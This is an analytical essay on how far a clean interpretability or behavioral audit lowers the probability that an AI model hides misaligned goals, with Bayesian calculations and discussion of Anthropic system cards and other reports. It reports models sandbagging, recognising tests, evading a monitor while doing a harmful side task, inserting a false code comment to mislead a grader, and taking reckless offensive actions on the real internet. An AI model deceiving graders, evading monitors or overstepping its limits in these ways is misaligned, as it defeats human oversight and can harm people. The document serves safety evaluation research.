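Even two methods together will miss some hidden problems, so a developer who finds nothing in a model awaiting release still has to estimate how likely a problem is. That estimate depends on how likely a problem was before anyone looked, the methods' measured detection and false alarm rates, and whether rates measured on test models hold for the new one.

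### The probability left after a clean result

Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has a hidden problem. Statisticians call this the *prior*. Let D be the method's detection rate and F its false-alarm rate. The method can give a clean result by missing a real problem, which has probability p(1 − D), or by correctly clearing a sound model, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − F). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a problem after a clean result is

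p(1 − D) ÷ [p(1 − D) + (1 − p)(1 − F)].

With a prior of 10%, 100 of 1,000 models would have a problem. A method with a detection rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would miss 53 of those 100 and clear 810 of the 900 sound models. Of the 863 models with clean results, 53 would therefore have a problem, or about 6%. With a detection rate of 22%, 78 of the 888 models with clean results would have a problem, or about 9%.

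The 22% is the success rate of AuditBench's agents on the hardest kind of model, and the 47% is slightly below their 51% success rate on the easiest kind. Those agents knew that every model had a planted behavior and could make up to ten guesses, so the rates may overstate how well a real audit would do. The prior and the false-alarm rate are assumptions.

If the false-alarm rate is as high as the detection rate, clean results are equally common for sound and unsound models, and the probability stays at 10%. A false-alarm rate that high is possible, since the auditor that Prasanna and colleagues tested reported a hidden behavior in 47% of trials with an unmodified Llama.

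With the original figures, an alarm changes the probability of a problem more than a clean result does. The method would flag 47 of the 100 models with a problem and 90 of the 900 without one, so an alarm raises the probability from 10% to 34%. An alarm multiplies the odds of a problem by 4.7. A clean result multiplies them by 0.59, a smaller change, because the method misses about half of all problems.

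For a clean reading to lower the probability of a hidden behavior from 10% to 1%, the method would need a detection rate of about 92%. Testers could establish that rate with 95% confidence if the method found all of 36 independently sampled behaviors, but AuditBench has only 14. Lowering the probability to 0.1% would require a detection rate of 99.2%, and testers would need about 370 behaviors to establish it in the same way.

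### Doubt about whether the rate transfers

All of this assumes that a rate measured on planted behaviors also holds for the model about to be released. A developer can include doubt on this point by estimating t, the probability that the method works as well on a real problem as it did in the tests. The simplest alternative is that the method can't see the problem at all and flags the model only as often as it would flag a sound one. The detection rate to use in Bayes' rule is then

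tD + (1 − t)F.

The table shows the probability of a problem after a clean result, again with a prior and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Detection rate on test models | t = 100% | t = 80% | t = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.8% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| 47% | 6.1% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 5.3% |

Doubt about transfer hardly matters for a weak method, because its clean results are weak evidence even without that doubt. For a strong method, it matters more than the detection rate. If the probability t that the detection rate transfers is 80%, improving detection from 90% to 99% lowers the probability of a problem after a clean result from 3.1% to 2.3%. Raising t to 95% with detection still at 90% would lower it to 1.7%. Adding test models built in new ways could raise t, but adding more of the same kind can't raise it much.

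One reason to keep t well below 100% is that success with an activation oracle fell from 41% to 16% when Szablewski and colleagues distilled behaviors from one model into another.

The move from test models to released ones might also favor white-box methods in one respect. Developers put far more effort into making a released model's replies sound friendly and honest than researchers put into a test model's. Asking a released model about its goals may therefore work worse than it did in tests, while training has put less pressure on its activations to look good. This is a conjecture, and it gives no reason to expect a particular probe or oracle to work on the released model.

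### What Anthropic found inside Claude Opus 4.6

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports on several white-box tools, including a sparse autoencoder, attribution graphs and what the card calls activation oracles. These oracles describe activations in free text without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later described this tool as a natural language autoencoder.

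Some positive readings needed careful follow-up. With the rigged calculation tool, features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers at first suspected that the model intended to deceive. The attribution graph traced the answer to the model's own earlier calculation, but deception features were also active after the answer, and according to a description of one activation there, the response was deceptive. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concludes that the model didn't set out to deceive but then recognized that its report was misleading. An auditor who stopped at the first features would have reached a harsher conclusion.

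The card also contains several clean results. In one analysis, researchers inspected by hand the autoencoder features whose activity had changed most during the later stages of training, and saw no particularly concerning pattern. In the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same analysis had revealed a dramatic rise in evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The method can therefore find at least one kind of problem, but one success isn't enough to estimate its detection rate for that kind, let alone for others.

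Another clean result came from a test for sandbagging. Researchers steered the model away from representations of being tested, and separately from representations of refusal, while it answered questions from two biology tests. Its accuracy didn't change significantly, and Anthropic reports this as no evidence of sandbagging. The result would be stronger evidence with a positive control, such as a model known to sandbag whose score rises under the same steering. Cedar and Oak, the sandbagging models in the auditing game, responded to passwords and formatting, so steering them away from representations of being tested might have had no effect.

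The steering also didn't fully remove the model's suspicion that it was being tested. On a blackmail test, the steered model almost stopped remarking on being tested, but descriptions of its activations still indicated the suspicion in a fairly high share of transcripts. Its good behavior under steering is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave if it believed the situation was real.

In Anthropic's automated audits, another model tries to provoke bad behavior. When researchers steered Claude Opus 4.5 by suppressing one of four directions related to evaluation awareness, it showed moderately more misaligned behavior than the unsteered model. Steering with random directions, used as a null control, had much smaller effects. Most of the increase was in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying the model. Anthropic gives two possible explanations.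 The ordinary tests may understate how often the model would cooperate with misuse after release, or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would recognize misuse by real users the same way.

Researchers also monitored features for evaluation awareness during training. One class of these features was active for "non-spurious reasons" in about 1 of every 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Anthropic doesn't say how many activations it set aside as spurious or how many cases the features missed. Without those numbers, readers can't calculate the detection rate or the share of alarms that were right.

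The card's black-box tests are easier to quantify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher who reviewed the suspicious ones found no explicit sandbagging. If the grader catches every case, the 95% upper bound on the rate of explicit sandbagging in such transcripts is 0.3%, and if it catches half, the bound is 0.6%. These bounds don't cover sandbagging that the model never mentions. Anthropic says a sufficiently subtle case of that kind "could easily go undetected" by its assessment.

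In another test, researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, which was another language model. It succeeded undetected in 18% of runs when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 46% when it could plan where the monitor couldn't see. These figures give a rough idea of how much the monitor misses, though they aren't miss rates, because the total includes runs in which Opus 4.6 failed at the side task. The white-box results described here come with no comparable figure.

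Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no egregious misalignment in Opus 4.6. However, the model commented so often on being tested that Apollo gave no formal assessment and said its testing should not count as evidence either way. A misaligned model that recognized the tests might have passed them as easily as an aligned one, so by Bayes' rule, passing should leave the probability of misalignment unchanged.

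### How the clean results enter the risk argument

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 uses these findings to argue that the model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by its own actions. The main concern is that the model might have *coherent misaligned goals*, meaning dangerous aims that it hides and pursues across many situations. Anthropic argues that a model trained in its usual way is "relatively unlikely" to have such goals, that its assessment found no evidence of them, and that Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be able to hide them from that assessment.

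These claims correspond to the prior, the clean result and the detection rate. Anthropic considers none of them sufficient alone, but together they support its verdict that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible." Anthropic states the prior and the detection rate in words, not numbers, so a reader can't check the calculation or see which claim contributes most to the verdict.

When a safety assessment concludes that a model probably has no hidden problem, most of that confidence may well come from the prior rather than the clean reading. If the chance of a hidden problem is 1% before the test, a clean reading from a method with a 47% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate lowers it only to 0.6%. Anyone examining the verdict should therefore start with the reasons for the low prior.

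One reason is that earlier models, including Opus 4.5, showed no warning signs of such goals in wide use. But this absence is itself a clean result with an unknown detection rate. Anthropic also draws some reassurance from limited white-box work on those models. If its methods have a blind spot, they could have missed the same problem in both generations, so the earlier record and the new reading are not independent evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model might avoid noticeable misbehavior for months after release, but considers this very unlikely to develop without earlier failures that would have revealed the risk.

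Another reason for a low prior is that researchers have found subtle misalignment hard to produce on purpose. Small changes to Anthropic's normal training didn't readily create it, and models trained to lie about certain topics usually admitted it when pressed. The model with a hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game needed intensive further training before it stopped confessing. This difficulty also makes the detection rate harder to measure. If researchers can rarely build a subtly misaligned model without heavy-handed training, they have few realistic examples for testing their methods.

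Anthropic considers its case weaker for *context-dependent misalignment*, in which a model pursues a dangerous goal only in certain situations. A clean result there depends more on whether testers happened to try those situations.

Claude models also do much of the checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided whether descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations referred to a test, and the model that wrote the descriptions was a fine-tuned early version of Opus 4.6. In the later study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grader classifies descriptions correctly, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true. If Claude models share a blind spot, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated systems.

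The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A clean result on a long task therefore covers only the parts someone chose to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that such a tool may be unable to put some information into words, for example the trigger of a backdoor.

### Assessments of later models

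In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's verdict that the model was the best-aligned it had released and had no "significant coherent misaligned goals," but probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk so far. Both can be true because risk depends on how much harm a model could do as well as how likely it is to try. The same clean result is therefore less reassuring for a more capable model.

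White-box tools found behavior in Mythos Preview that its written output didn't explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task in which the model had to work without macros, which are small automated scripts. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model represented the line as a way to mislead the grader.

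Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools revealed an unwritten suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral tests. The true share could be quite different. If s is the share of transcripts in which the model had this suspicion, the tools should flag

sD + (1 − s)F

of all transcripts. Suppose F is 4%, the rate at which a similar measurement flagged ordinary programming work by Opus 4.6. If the tools catch every case, s is 26%. If they catch half, it is 54%. The 29% figure alone can't distinguish between a quarter of the transcripts and more than half.

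In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a misaligned model could use fairly simple strategies to pass all of Anthropic's evaluations, provided it settled on them during training without being noticed. He says Anthropic's own test with a model organism confirms this. He still accepts Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview, because he thinks a model would have to be considerably smarter to pose this problem. He disagrees about later models, for which the claim that a model couldn't hide its goals would be less convincing.

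Even an accurate error rate can mislead readers who apply it to the wrong system. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. A rate measured on one component doesn't show how often the whole system would miss something.

Anthropic reached similar verdicts on later models. It again called the alignment risk very low for Claude Opus 4.8, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.8*). Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties.

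In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware it was crossing a line.

In a later review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes a case outside the planned tests in which Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet while working on an exercise. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary, but its actions were consistent with knowing the setting was real. When researchers altered the transcript to make this clearer, the model still took offensive actions.

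Anthropic calls this behavior misaligned but narrow, because its models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises. The incident is therefore consistent with a claim that a model lacks coherent misaligned goals. But it shows that a model without hidden long-term aims can still do serious damage while pursuing its assigned task, so evaluators need to specify which problem a clean result covers.

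### How much reliability to expect

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The usual argument for this is that a capable deceptive model could give whatever answers people wanted to hear, but would have much more trouble faking its internal processes. Anthropic's findings offer some support. On 7 of the 16 evaluations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested awareness of a test in more than 5% of transcripts, although the model never mentioned it.

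However, "most" covers a wide range of detection rates. With the same 10% prior and false-alarm rate, the probability of a problem after a clean result is about 6% if the method detects 51% of problems and about 1% if it detects 90%. Both figures assume perfect transfer.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper on why deception is hard to label, once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards but no longer does. He argues that people who hold that view judge black-box tests strictly but overlook equally basic problems with their own methods. Interpretability tools have inherent errors, and a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception can't easily tell whether it is absent or was missed. He doubts that either approach could, without a breakthrough, provide highly reliable safeguards against an AI far more intelligent than people, tentatively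 defining high reliability as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If 99.9% were the required detection rate, a method would have to detect all of 2,995 independently sampled behaviors for testers to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

In principle, researchers could guard against deception without finding it, by running only the part of the model they understand and leaving out the rest, along with anything hidden there. This would require understanding nearly all of the model, but current explanations account for only part of what happens even in small pieces of one. A reconstruction that appears well understood may also carry over information that nobody has noticed.

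Nanda still wants interpretability among a developer's safeguards, because its errors are partly independent of those of black-box tests. How much it adds depends on how many of the problems missed by those tests it can find. If black-box tests find 40 of 100 hidden problems, a white-box method finds 47, and 35 are found by both, the white-box method finds only 12 of the 60 that the black-box tests missed. After clean black-box tests, a clean white-box result should therefore be interpreted using a detection rate of 20%. If the two methods' misses were fully independent, the rate would still be 47%.

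Researchers in *AI control*, an approach closely associated with Redwood Research, rely less on detecting deception and look for ways to get useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. One objection from this perspective is that an internal reading might not convince other people that a model is deceptive unless its behavior also shows it. A developer also couldn't learn from a correct reading how to use such a model safely.

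Google DeepMind's interpretability team later turned to what it calls a pragmatic approach. It no longer treats near-complete understanding of a model as necessary, and it tests methods on practical tasks where it can measure their success and compare them with simpler techniques. The team considers interpretability good at producing insights into a model's behavior but poor at explaining it completely or precisely, so it prefers to investigate specific incidents, for example by asking whether a model that put a security flaw into a program was scheming or confused. Collecting evidence about one incident is more realistic than proving that a model has no harmful goals.

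This preference suits a method that misses about half of all problems, because the method's alarms change the odds of a problem much more than its clean results do. But an investigator who wants to show that a model was scheming needs a low false-alarm rate. If the detection and false-alarm rates were both 47%, an alarm would leave the probability of a problem at its starting value of 10%.
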